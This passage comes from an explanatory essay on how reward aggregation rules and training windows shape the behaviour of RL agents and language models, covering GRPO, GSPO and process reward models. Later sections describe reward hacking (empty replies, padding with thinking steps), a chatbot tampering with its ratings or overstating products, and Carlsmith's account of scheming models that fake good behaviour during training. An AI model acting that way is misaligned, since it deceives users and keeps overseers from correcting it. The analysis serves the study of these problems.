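where φₙ is the total number of events found so far and tₙ is the time elapsed. When one adds up these rewards, the terms in between cancel and leave n · φₙ/tₙ, apart from a constant that ceases to matter in a long run. Dividing by n decisions gives φₙ/tₙ, which is events per second.

After two short trips, the robot has found 4 spills in 20 seconds. A third short trip earns a reward of 0.2. A long trip would bring the total to 7 spills in 80 seconds, so its reward would be 3 × 0.0875 − 2 × 0.2, or about −0.14, even though it would find more spills than a short trip.

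After a hundred short trips, the reward for the same long trip is −0.66. The reward therefore depends on running totals that Shah and colleagues do not include in the robot's state, so the learner has to treat some of the variation as noise. A designer could instead multiply each trip's duration by the best reward rate the robot has achieved and subtract the result from the trip's reward. At 0.2 per second, a short trip earns 2 − 2 = 0 and a long one earns 3 − 12 = −9, whenever the robot makes them. However, the learner then has to estimate the best rate.

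A robot that maximises events per second may neglect distant rooms altogether, as the robot with two trips would. For emergencies, Shah and colleagues suggest minimising the average time between an event and its detection. This average includes the time that undetected events have waited so far, so the score keeps getting worse while the robot stays away.

### How GRPO weights tokens

When a language model learns by reinforcement learning, each step is usually one token, and the model itself produces the token that ends the answer. In mathematics and programming, a program often checks the result and gives a single reward at the end. A widely used training method for such tasks is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced in 2024.

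GRPO samples a group of answers to the same problem and compares their rewards. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and half the group is right, the right answers have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. Every token in an answer gets the whole answer's advantage. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, write the quantity that training maximises as

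J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ)

averaged over problems. G is the number of answers in the group, Tᵢ the number of tokens in answer i and Aᵢ its advantage. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the probability of token t under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. The minimum and the *clip* function, which keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, remove the gain from changing a token's probability too far in one round. The *loss* that training minimises is −J, and some versions add a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier model.

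The factor 1/Tᵢ makes each token's weight depend on the length of its answer. With an advantage of −1, each token has a weight of −1/100 in a 100-token answer and −1/1,000 in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore pushes down each token of the long wrong answer a tenth as hard as each token of the short one. The same ratio applies when training pushes up the tokens of right answers of the same lengths.

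This averages the loss and leaves the reward unchanged. The checker gives a wrong answer 0 whether it has 100 tokens or 1,000, so padding it would not raise the model's average reward. GRPO's formula gives every token the full advantage, and the division comes only when training averages the loss over tokens. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, instead describe GRPO as splitting the reward evenly among the tokens.

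Dividing by an answer's length changes the direction of learning. In *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) derive the gradient of expected reward, the direction in which a small change to the model raises its average reward fastest. Their formula multiplies an answer's reward by a sum over all its tokens, without dividing by length.

At the start of an update, with the advantages held fixed, GRPO's gradient is correct for a task where each answer's return is its advantage divided by its length. In that task, a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 scores −0.01 at 100 tokens and −0.001 at 1,000. On problems the model usually gets wrong, it would do better with longer answers, just as an agent with a bad first reward can raise its mean reward by idling. On problems it usually gets right, it would do better with shorter answers.

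### Other ways to average the tokens

Suppose a group has two right answers, of 100 and 300 tokens, and two wrong ones, of 600 and 1,000 tokens. The table shows the weight of a single token in each answer under three rules, scaled so that a plain average over all 2,000 tokens gives each token a weight of 1 or −1. The last column shows the right answers' share of the total absolute weight.

| Rule | Right, 100 tokens | Right, 300 tokens | Wrong, 600 tokens | Wrong, 1,000 tokens | Share of right answers |
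|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average within each answer (GRPO) | 5 | 1.67 | −0.83 | −0.5 | 50% |
| Average over all tokens (DAPO) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 20% |
| Balanced aggregation | 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.63 | −0.63 | 50% |

DAPO, a training method from 2025, averages over all the tokens in a group, so a token's weight no longer depends on the length of its own answer. Dr. GRPO, which Zichen Liu and others proposed the same year, drops both the division by answer length and the division of rewards by their standard deviation. Every token then has the same weight apart from its advantage, as in the gradient of expected reward.

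Huang and colleagues object that averaging over all tokens makes the balance between right and wrong answers depend on their lengths. In the example, the wrong answers have 80 per cent of the tokens and therefore 80 per cent of the weight. They call this a bias, but longer answers also contribute more terms to the exact gradient of expected reward. Their underlying objection is that such an imbalance makes training unstable, and only experiments can settle whether it does.

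An alternative, *balanced aggregation*, averages separately over the tokens of right answers and the tokens of wrong answers, then weights the two averages by the number of answers in each set. Tokens in long and short right answers therefore have the same weight, and right answers and wrong answers each have the same total weight as in GRPO.

They compared the three rules on two of Alibaba's open Qwen models and two sets of mathematics problems, keeping everything else the same. The table shows accuracy at the end of training, averaged over six mathematics and coding benchmarks, with the best result in each row in bold.

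| Model and training data | Average within each answer | Average over all tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | **34.5%** | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | **33.2%** |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | **47.0%** |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | **46.4%** |

Balanced aggregation finished first in three cases out of four, but two of those leads are only 0.3 points, and such scores can be noisy. *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports four tests of one model on competition problems, each averaging eight attempts. The averages differed by about 2 points on one benchmark and nearly 4 on another. The 2.1-point lead for Qwen3-1.7B on DAPO-17k is therefore better evidence than the two 0.3-point leads.

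Huang and colleagues expect an average over all tokens to do better when answers vary widely in length, and an average within each answer to do better when wrong answers are much longer than right ones. They report the first condition for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the second for Qwen3-1.7B. The final accuracies match this prediction in three of the four cases. The loss also stayed well above zero during training with the average over all tokens, but near zero with the other two rules. This follows directly from the greater weight that the average over all tokens gives long wrong answers (in the example, the loss would start at 0.6), so it confirms the imbalance but doesn't show that the imbalance is harmful.

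### GSPO and whole-answer clipping

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), another method from 2025, uses one ratio for the whole answer, whereas GRPO uses one per token. GSPO's ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is their product raised to the power 1/T, where T is the number of tokens in the answer. The formula has no separate average over tokens, but the exponent 1/T becomes a factor in the gradient, so a token's weight still shrinks as its answer gets longer.

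Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that dividing by length matters little in GRPO, where right and wrong answers have about equal influence on each update, and much more in GSPO. They attribute the difference to clipping, which removes a right answer from the update once its ratio rises past an upper limit and a wrong answer once its ratio falls past a lower one. GSPO removes all of an answer's tokens together. Liu and colleagues set the limits 0.25 per cent above 1 and 0.2 per cent below it, so wrong answers reach theirs sooner. Right answers then dominate the update, and dividing by length favours the short ones among them.

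When a Qwen model that handles both images and text was trained with each method, changing only the loss, its answers grew longer under GRPO and steadily shorter under GSPO. Adding harder mathematics problems to the training data made answers grow longer under GSPO too. GSPO's loss may push towards shorter answers, but a task that rewards more reasoning can outweigh that effect.

The paper's own method, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's contribution to the objective by the answer's length, which cancels the 1/T in the gradient. The table compares LUSPO with GSPO on text-only mathematics. Accuracy is averaged over four benchmarks for the smaller model and two for the larger one.

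| Model | GSPO: tokens per answer | LUSPO: tokens per answer | GSPO: accuracy | LUSPO: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 37.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 68.0% | 80.0% |

The gains are large, but the answers were also 51 and 63 per cent longer, and the comparison did not include GRPO. In the tests with images, which did include it, LUSPO averaged 45.6 per cent, GRPO 44.0 and GSPO 43.6, though LUSPO scored below GRPO on two of the six benchmarks. LUSPO gives every token the same weight whatever the length of the answer, so long wrong answers can outweigh short right ones, the imbalance that Huang and colleagues try to avoid.

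### How much the division matters in GRPO

Samineni and colleagues disagree with Liu and colleagues about GRPO. They attribute the growth in answer length during training mainly to spreading credit evenly over tokens, together with the scaling by length. DeepSeek had instead presented longer answers as a sign that its R1 model was learning to reason and check its own work.

The evidence comes from a small Qwen model trained on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, right answers became only slightly longer, while wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer. A simpler method that learned from both right and wrong answers produced the same pattern, but one that learned only from right answers kept both kinds at similar lengths.

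Learning from wrong answers seems to lengthen them, as the formula predicts. But this comparison varies which answers the model learns from, so it doesn't directly test the effect of dividing by length. The problems the model still gets wrong late in training are also probably harder, and harder problems may lead to longer attempts under any loss.

Mu and colleagues tested removing the division on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on wrong answers or only on right ones. This should make the effect of length easiest to see, because neither kind of answer can offset the other. Without the division, accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems fell from 35.0 to 33.2 per cent when the model was trained on wrong answers, and from 34.0 to 33.7 per cent when it was trained on right ones.

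Those figures are for accuracy, but the same experiment provides indirect evidence about answer length. The researchers also tested the models with a limit of 8,192 tokens, which lowers a model's score more if its answers are long. For the model trained on wrong answers, the score fell by 5.3 points with the division and 4.9 without it. If the division had made its answers much longer, the difference would probably be bigger.

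The effect may vary between models. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found that averaging within each answer made training unstable for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and its wrong answers became much longer than its right ones. Training stayed stable for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to write long solutions by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Early in training, the standard deviation of answer length for a given problem was 110 per cent of the mean for the first model and 45 per cent for the second. When a group's answers are about the same length, dividing by length hardly changes their relative weights. Mu and colleagues used a model of the second kind, which could explain why they saw so little difference.

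### Putting length into the reward

A designer who wants shorter answers can change the reward itself so that the model gains by stopping sooner. One of the methods Nohara and colleagues tested subtracts β × length × the model's success rate on the problem, so extra tokens reduce the reward more on easy problems. At β = 0.0001 and a success rate of 50 per cent, another 1,000 tokens lower the reward by 0.05, while a correct answer earns 1.

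That penalty can have more influence than its size suggests if training divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has two right answers of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens. At a success rate of 100 per cent, their rewards are 0.9 and 0.8, and their advantages are 1 and −1. With β ten times smaller, the rewards are 0.99 and 0.98, but the advantages are still 1 and −1. On problems where every answer is right, the model then learns only from length.

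Mu and colleagues applied a similar reward only to problems that the model got right at least 75 per cent of the time. It gave a bonus to right answers shorter than the group's average and a penalty to longer ones. Together with a limit of 8,192 tokens during training, this cut the average answer from 6,057 tokens to 4,492, while the limit alone cut it to 5,719. Accuracy stayed close to its original level, partly because the researchers considered only versions that had lost no more than 1 point on a validation set, and picked the one with the shortest answers.

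Shorter answers can be more accurate. Nohara and colleagues trained many versions of three models to write at different lengths, and accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base with a length penalty scored 24.7 per cent, using about 6,600 tokens per answer. Without a penalty, the model scored 19.5 per cent, using more than 12,000. On the harder AIME 2025, however, two of the models kept improving up to the longest answers tested.

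The best length also depended on how the researchers combined repeated answers to the same problem. Past the length at which single answers were most accurate, their accuracy levelled off or fell. Answers varied more, but the most common answer to each problem was right more often. Someone who averages the scores of single answers would therefore prefer a model that writes less than someone who takes a majority vote would.

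## Scoring by the best, the worst or the last result

Some aggregation rules use only one result from a sequence. Suppose an agent has scored 2, 9 and 4 in its first three attempts and is about to make a fourth. The table shows its return after that attempt under four rules.

| Fourth result | Sum | Maximum | Minimum | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 20 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
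| 10 | 25 | 10 | 2 | 10 |

Under the maximum, the agent keeps its 9, so a lower result doesn't reduce its score. This favours risky attempts. For example, a safe attempt might always score 5, while a risky one has a 30 per cent chance of scoring 8 and otherwise scores 0. Ten safe attempts have a sum of 50, while ten risky ones have an expected sum of 24. But the expected maximum is 5 for ten safe attempts, 7.77 for ten risky ones, and 7.88 for nine risky ones and one safe one. The agent can make the safe attempt at any point, but should make it first if the run might stop early.

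When the worst result sets the score, a further step can lower the score but never raise it. If each step scores 1 but has a 1 per cent chance of scoring 0, the expected minimum is 0.90 over 10 steps and 0.37 over 100. An agent that controls the length of its run should therefore stop as soon as it can. After one bad result, however, further results lower the score only if they are worse. The agent in the table has already scored 2, so scoring 2 again would not change its minimum.

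When the last result sets the score, earlier results matter only for how they affect it. A coding agent can break a program halfway through its work as long as the program runs at the end. If the agent doesn't know when the work will end, it has to keep the program working throughout. If it can save its best version and restore it before the end, its final score equals its best score. Failed experiments then don't lower the score, just as when only the best result counts.

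Many language models train on a single reward at the end of an answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the reward as zero for every token before the last, so the sum equals the final score. If the final score is never negative, it also equals the maximum, so the choice between the sum, the maximum and the last result matters only when earlier steps or attempts have their own scores.

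### Working backwards from the end

The discounted minimum N follows the same backward calculation as the discounted maximum M:

Mₜ = max(rₜ, γMₜ₊₁)

Nₜ = min(rₜ, γNₜ₊₁)

For rewards of 2, 0 and 6 with γ = 0.9, M is 6 at the last step, max(0, 5.4) = 5.4 at the second and max(2, 4.86) = 4.86 at the first.

After the final step, the maximum M starts at minus infinity and the minimum N at plus infinity, so that the last reward sets the first value of each. If N started at 0, as a sum does, every plan whose rewards are all positive would get a minimum of 0. These starting values also make the end of an episode count as the worst possible future under a maximum and the best possible one under a minimum.

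This calculation covers only the rewards still to come, which can mislead an agent when outcomes are random. Suppose an agent already has a 7 and can choose between a certain 6 and a gamble that gives 10 with a 20 per cent chance and otherwise 0. The certain 6 is better on later rewards alone, since the gamble averages 2. But the agent's overall maximum would stay at 7 with the certain 6 and average 7.6 with the gamble. To choose correctly, the agent needs its state to include its best result so far. In *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, Tang and colleagues mention earlier work that adds variables to the state to handle random outcomes. Their own method leaves the state unchanged, which is enough for a maximum or minimum if outcomes aren't random.

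Random outcomes also create the gap between the expected maximum and the maximum of expected rewards, as in the earlier example with two coin tosses. The gap grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of scoring 1, the expected maximum of ten independent attempts is 0.65. The maximum of the expected rewards is 0.1 however many attempts the agent makes, so an agent that maximises it sees no benefit in trying again. The minimum of expected rewards overestimates the expected minimum. A run of 100 steps, each with a 1 per cent chance of failure, has an expected minimum of 0.37, but the minimum of its expected rewards is 0.99, which makes the run look almost safe.

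Tang and colleagues consider both quantities legitimate objectives for different purposes. Their experiments with PPO, where the agent's choices are random, in effect combine expected rewards. To optimise the expected maximum, they suggest learning the whole distribution of possible returns.

### The same task under different rules

The first experiment uses a three-by-four grid that the agent has to cross from one corner to the other. Each step has a small penalty that depends on the cell, and reaching the goal earns a positive reward. With a discounted maximum, the agent ignored the penalties and favoured shorter paths. With a minimum it was risk-averse, and with a mean it sought a high average reward per step. For each rule, all three training runs reached the same solution.

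Comparing two routes shows where these preferences come from. The short route takes five moves and the long one takes seven, and the last move of each earns 1. Each earlier move has a penalty of 0.05, except the second move of the short route, which has a penalty of 0.3.

| Rule | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 0.26 | **0.30** |
| Discounted maximum, γ = 0.9 | **0.66** | 0.53 |
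| Minimum | −0.30 | **−0.05** |
| Mean | **0.11** | 0.10 |

The short route has the higher discounted maximum only because each extra move discounts the reward at the goal further. When scored by the minimum, the agent has no reason to reach the goal, since it could circle among the low-penalty cells forever and still get −0.05.

Tang and colleagues then trained TD3 agents to land a simulated spacecraft. The agent receives rewards for approaching the pad, touching down softly and staying upright, and penalties for burning fuel, hitting the ground hard and drifting away. They used a discount factor of 0.99 for the sums and the maximum.

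| Rule | Behaviour of the lander |
|---|---|
| Discounted sum | Smooth descent with little fuel |
| Discounted maximum | Aggressive thrust and erratic flight, with a higher risk of hard landings |
| Minimum | Cautious descent without sudden changes of thrust |
| Discounted sum plus discounted maximum | Similar to the sum, but slightly more aggressive |
| Discounted sum minus variance | Stayed in the air until the mission ended |

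The researchers explain the last result by the large reward or penalty that comes with any landing, which raises the variance. But the strength of this effect depends on the units of reward. A landing that earns 100 at step 50, with zeros before it, has a discounted sum of 61 and a variance of 196, so its return is −135, which is worse than the return of 0 from hovering. If the same landing earned 1, the discounted sum would be 0.61 and the variance 0.02, and landing would be better. Variance grows with the square of the reward, so a designer who uses this rule has to choose a weight for the variance.

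The minimum worked badly on two walking robots. The one-legged Hopper's lowest reward usually came from the penalty for moving its joints, so the agent stopped using them and fell over at once. The four-legged Ant stayed close to the ground until it collapsed. The same rule had made the lander careful, probably because crashing brings a large penalty. In Hopper, a fall just ends the episode, so no worse reward can follow. The maximum made both robots lunge for speed and lose their balance.

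These experiments are good evidence that the rule alone can change behaviour, since the rewards and the learning method stayed the same. The explanations are less well supported, because the researchers drew them from four runs per rule and sample trajectories, and didn't test them by varying the rewards.

The financial experiment used the *Sharpe ratio*, which divides the mean of investment returns by their standard deviation. An unusually good month can lower this ratio. For example, monthly gains of 1, 2, 1 and 2 per cent have a ratio of 3, but if the last gain is 6 per cent, the ratio falls to 1.2. The agent divided its money among 11 sectors of the American stock market. It trained on five years of data at a time, and its final test came two years later. Over five random seeds, the new method had a mean ratio of 1.12 with a standard deviation of 0.92. Two earlier methods scored 0.48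 ± 0.79 and 0.29 ± 1.22. If the seeds are independent, each lead is only about 1.2 times its standard error, so the experiment doesn't establish that the new method is better.

### Rewriting the same program

When a language model revises its own work and each draft is scored, its designers must decide how much credit to give an early draft for a later success. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Kevin* using CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The model writes a kernel, learns whether it works and how fast it runs, and tries again. An incorrect kernel scores 0. A correct one scores 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation, so a kernel that matches the standard speed scores 1.3.

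The researchers first tried giving each turn its own score, but early drafts then got no credit for the fast kernels they led to. They also tried giving every turn the best score in the run, which ignored what each turn had contributed. They then tried scoring each turn by the discounted sum or the discounted maximum of its own score and all later ones, with γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.8.

The table applies these rules to a run that scores 0, 0.8, 2.3 and 0. The last column shows how willing each rule makes a model to sacrifice a turn. It assumes that two turns remain and that the model can either play safe and score 1.3 on each, or experiment and score 0 now. The column gives the score the model would have to exceed on the next turn for the experiment to be worthwhile.

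| Rule | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Next score needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | 0 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0 | No score is enough |
| Best score for all turns | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.4 | 0.69 | 1.72 | 2.3 | 0 | 4.55 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.8 | 2.11 | 2.64 | 2.3 | 0 | 2.93 |
| Discounted maximum, γ = 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 2.3 | 0 | 3.25 |
| Discounted maximum, γ = 0.8 | 1.47 | 1.84 | 2.3 | 0 | 1.63 |

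Giving every turn the best score rewards the fourth turn, which broke the program, as much as the third, which wrote the best version. A subtler problem with the sum at γ = 0.8 is that it gives the second turn more than the third, because the second turn's total includes its own score and most of the third's.

Baronio and colleagues tested the four discounted rules with 16 parallel runs of eight turns for each task. The best training rule depended on how many turns the model got in testing. With eight turns, the sum at γ = 0.4 did best, although its first-turn kernels were slower and less often correct. With fewer turns, the maximum at γ = 0.8 did better.

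The model trained on the sum at γ = 0.4 won over eight turns, even though that rule needs the largest later gain of the four to justify a failed experiment. It also won although the test judged each run by its fastest correct kernel, which is a maximum rather than a sum. Easier credit assignment may be the reason. At γ = 0.4, a score three turns later has a weight of 6 per cent, compared with 51 per cent at γ = 0.8, so each turn's reward depends mostly on what that turn and the next one achieved.

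The way training computes advantages may also matter, because it compares the rewards from all turns of a task with one another. If every kernel scored 1, the first of four turns would get a reward of 2.95 under the sum at γ = 0.8 and 1.62 at γ = 0.4, while the last would get 1. Late turns would therefore look worse than early ones even though the kernels were equally good, though much less so at γ = 0.4. This offset should average out over many samples, but it makes learning noisier.

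The ranking is tentative. The researchers say that limited computing power kept them from running more thorough comparisons, such as varying the number of turns in training.

Their better-known result compares the final model, Kevin, with one trained on single attempts. Kevin trained on runs of four turns, using the sum at γ = 0.4. Both models started from QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and wrote 128 kernels for each of 100 new tasks. For each task, the fastest correct kernel's speed is measured relative to the standard implementation, with 0 if the model failed the task. The reported speed is the mean over all tasks.

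| How the model used its 128 kernels | Kevin: speed | Single-turn model: speed | Kevin: tasks solved | Single-turn model: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 runs of 8 turns | 1.10 | 0.85 | 82% | 82% |
| 32 runs of 4 turns | 1.02 | 0.81 | 83% | 79% |
| 128 runs of 1 turn | 0.65 | 0.70 | 76% | 73% |

Each model wrote the faster kernels in the setting it had trained for. The comparison supports training on several turns if the model will get several turns when it is used. It provides little evidence about sums and maximums, because Kevin, unlike the single-turn model, also saw feedback on its earlier kernels during training.

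### Summing the steps of an argument

In mathematics, a *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, so a designer has to combine the step scores within each answer. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Summation* that adding the scores led a language model to write introductory "thinking" steps and never solve the problem. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest step score instead.

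One of their examples is a wrong answer with nine steps. The first three are thinking, and the other six attempt the solution. The table shows each step's score and the return that training assigns to it. Under the sum, a step's return is the total of the scores from that step onwards. Under the minimum, every step up to and including the worst one gets the lowest score as its return, and later steps get 0.

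| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Return, sum | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Return, minimum | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | 0 | 0 |

If we ignore the baseline that training subtracts, using the sum makes all three thinking steps more likely and all six solution steps less likely, including two that the reward model scored highly. Using the minimum makes the thinking steps less likely too, because they led to a wrong answer.

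In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a smooth approximation of the minimum. They multiply each score rᵢ by the weight exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T), which is largest for the lowest scores, then add up the results as usual, so the rest of the training code can stay the same. With T = 0.1, the value they used in training, the nine-step answer gets −0.66, close to its true minimum of −0.70.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that specialises in mathematics, on about 8,000 problems. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks.

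| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 39.5% |
| Sum of step scores, at step 80 | About 30% |
| Minimum of step scores | 49.3% |
| Reward for correct final answers only | 48.3% |
| Minimum of step scores, plus a final-answer reward on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

Training with the sum collapsed at step 25, with or without the final-answer rewards, while training with the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The sizes of the gains are less certain. The last three rows come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they aren't directly comparable with the sum at step 80. The reported average for the minimum alone is 49.3, but the five benchmark scores listed for it average 48.3, so at least one of those figures must be wrong. The lead in the bottom row comes almost entirely from AMC23, where that model scored 82.5 per cent and the other two scored 60. On the other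 four benchmarks, all three models average between 45 and 46 per cent.

The collapse is hard to dismiss because it left the model worse than before training, but it has two possible causes. Summing the step scores gives credit to thinking steps in wrong answers, and it also produces larger returns as answers get longer, which can make training unstable. The mean of the step scores has the same range as a single score, so training on the mean would help to separate these causes.

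The minimum also doesn't remove the incentive to stop before solving anything. If the model in the example had stopped after three steps, its sum would have been 2.71 instead of 2.54, and its minimum would have been 0.75 instead of −0.70. Six more steps that each scored 0.9 and completed a correct solution would have raised the sum to 8.11 but left the minimum at 0.75, the same as for the unfinished solution. The advantage of the minimum seems to come from what the model learns from its wrong answers early in training.

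A failure later in training fits this account. With the minimum of the step scores as its only reward, the model began giving empty or irrelevant replies, such as "Thank you.", at training step 270. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which scores each step without taking into account that no more steps will follow. But using the minimum favors such a reply, because it contains no bad step. The final-answer reward on a tenth of the problems prevented this, since an empty reply never earns it.

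### Exploring when early attempts don't count

If an agent gets several attempts at the same task, the rule for combining its scores also determines when it should explore. Suppose it can open a box that it knows contains 5, or a new box that has a 30 per cent chance of containing 10 and is otherwise empty. Both boxes refill with the same contents before each attempt. The table shows the expected return of three plans for two attempts.

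| Plan | Sum | Maximum | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known box twice | **10** | 5 | 5 |
| New box first, then the better one | 9.5 | **6.5** | **6.5** |
| Known box first, then the new one | 8 | **6.5** | 3 |

If the agent is scored by the sum of its rewards, exploring isn't worth the reward it gives up until the agent has at least three attempts. If only the final reward counts, the agent loses nothing by exploring on any attempt except the last, where exploring has no use. If only the highest reward counts, the agent can explore on either of two attempts, because choosing the known box on the other guarantees at least that box's reward.

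Discounting across attempts makes exploration less attractive. In this example, the new box is worth trying under a discounted sum only if the weights of all the attempts add up to more than 2.33. At γ = 0.4, the value used to train Kevin, their sum never exceeds 1.67, so the agent should keep opening the known box however many attempts it has.

Even when exploring could increase the sum of rewards, an agent trained on that sum may fail to learn to explore. Exploration helps only if the agent then acts on what it finds, and an untrained agent may not. With five attempts, always opening the known box gives 25. If the agent tries the new box first and, when it contains 10, goes back to it on a fraction q of later attempts, its expected total is 23 + 6q. Exploring therefore lowers its expected total until q passes one third, and training may eliminate exploration before then. If only the last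 attempt counts, the expected return is 5 + 1.5q with exploration and 5 without it, so exploring never lowers the expected return.

Ben Norman and Jeff Clune designed First-Explore (2023) to avoid this problem. It trains one policy only to explore and another only to exploit what the first finds. They report that existing methods, which maximise total reward over all attempts, fail to explore when exploring means giving up early reward, and that First-Explore does much better in those cases. A designer who leaves early attempts unscored also leaves any damage in them unpenalised, unless it affects the attempts that count. That may be harmless in a simulator, but not for an agent that spends money or moves real equipment.

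Systems that train language models to revise code score early attempts differently. Baronio and colleagues describe an earlier system, RLEF, that gives one pass-or-fail reward for the last version of a program, so earlier versions can fail without penalty. They suspect that this wastes training data, so they count every turn instead. Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari (2026), in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, let a model refine a kernel for up to five turns. Their reward formula scores each kernel on its own correctness, speed and structure, with no share of later scores, so a failed draft gets no credit for revealing something useful. The three systems also differ in their models, tasks and feedback, so their results can't show which rule leads to better exploration.

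## Effects that fall outside the training window

If a reward or penalty arrives after the training window closes, it doesn't count towards the return, so training gives the agent no direct reason to seek or avoid it. A short window can therefore work as a safety measure by removing the reward for harmful schemes that take longer to succeed, though it also removes the penalty for actions that cause harm later.

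Suppose a shop's chatbot gets its reward from customers' ratings. It can overstate a product's quality, which raises its reward by 1 today and lowers it by 3 next week, when the customer finds out. It can also tamper with the rating system, which lowers its reward by 1 today and raises it by 5 next week.

| Action | Reward today | Reward next week | Return if only today counts | Return if both count |
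|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstate quality | +1 | −3 | +1 | −2 |
| Tamper with ratings | −1 | +5 | −1 | +4 |

With the short window, the chatbot gains by overstating and loses by tampering. The long window reverses both. Neither window removes both bad incentives, so the designer would have to change the rewards too.

### The episode on paper and the episode in training

The window a designer has in mind may differ from the one training uses. Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the two in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power. His *intuitive episode* is a natural unit that the designer decides to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The *incentivised episode* is the period over which training actively penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from 1 January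 to 1 July, the incentivised episode may be much shorter than six months, but it can't be longer, because nothing that happens after training can affect an update.

Language models show how the two can differ. Carlsmith points out that training a model to predict the next token also favours computation that helps with later tokens, even though one might call each prediction an episode. This is because in a transformer, the network design behind most language models, the computation at one token also feeds into the predictions of later tokens.

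A model may also learn a goal that extends beyond the incentivised episode. Carlsmith's example is a model rewarded for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. It could learn the goal of maximising its coins in those ten minutes or over all time. If both goals lead it to collect the same number in ten minutes, the reward doesn't favour either. Training might produce the longer-term goal because it is simpler for the network to represent, or that goal might persist despite a slightly lower score. Similarly, evolution has produced some people who care about what happens in a trillion years, though it has run for only a few billion.

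Training puts some pressure on the longer-term goal if that goal changes what the model does within the ten minutes. A model that spends eight minutes building a mine for later would collect fewer coins, so training would discourage that behavior. The pressure disappears if the model understands that it is in training and collects coins now to keep training from changing its goal. A short window therefore removes one source of long-term goals but does not rule them out.

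### How selection lengthens the window

Krueger and colleagues showed in 2020 that a second layer of learning can extend the incentivised episode without changing the rewards. In their cooperate-or-defect test, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers the learner's reward by ½ now and raises it by 1 at the next step, so a learner with γ = 0 should defect.

The basic learner used REINFORCE, which makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it. A learner that cooperated on the previous step gets an extra reward of 1 on the current step, whichever action it takes. Averaged over the learner's possible actions, this extra reward doesn't shift the policy toward cooperating or defecting, so only the ½ advantage of defecting shifts it.

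*Population-based training* adds selection among learners. Many learners train in parallel, and at regular intervals the procedure replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. It also makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Krueger and colleagues ranked the learners by their reward at the last step of each interval. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 at that step and one that always defects gets −½, so selection favours cooperators even though each learner's own updates favour defecting.

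Selection led to cooperation most often in large populations with short intervals. The researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and shorter intervals give the procedure more chances to copy it.

Cooperation also appeared when selection took place after every step, even though the later reward a learner gains by cooperating comes too late to affect its current rank. This is because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, and so has a higher reward now. Suppose five learners all cooperate, for a reward of 0 each, and then one of them defects. It gets ½, so selection copies it over another learner, which also gets ½ the first time it defects. But a learner that defects twice in a row gets −½, less than the cooperators get, so selection soon replaces both defectors with cooperators.

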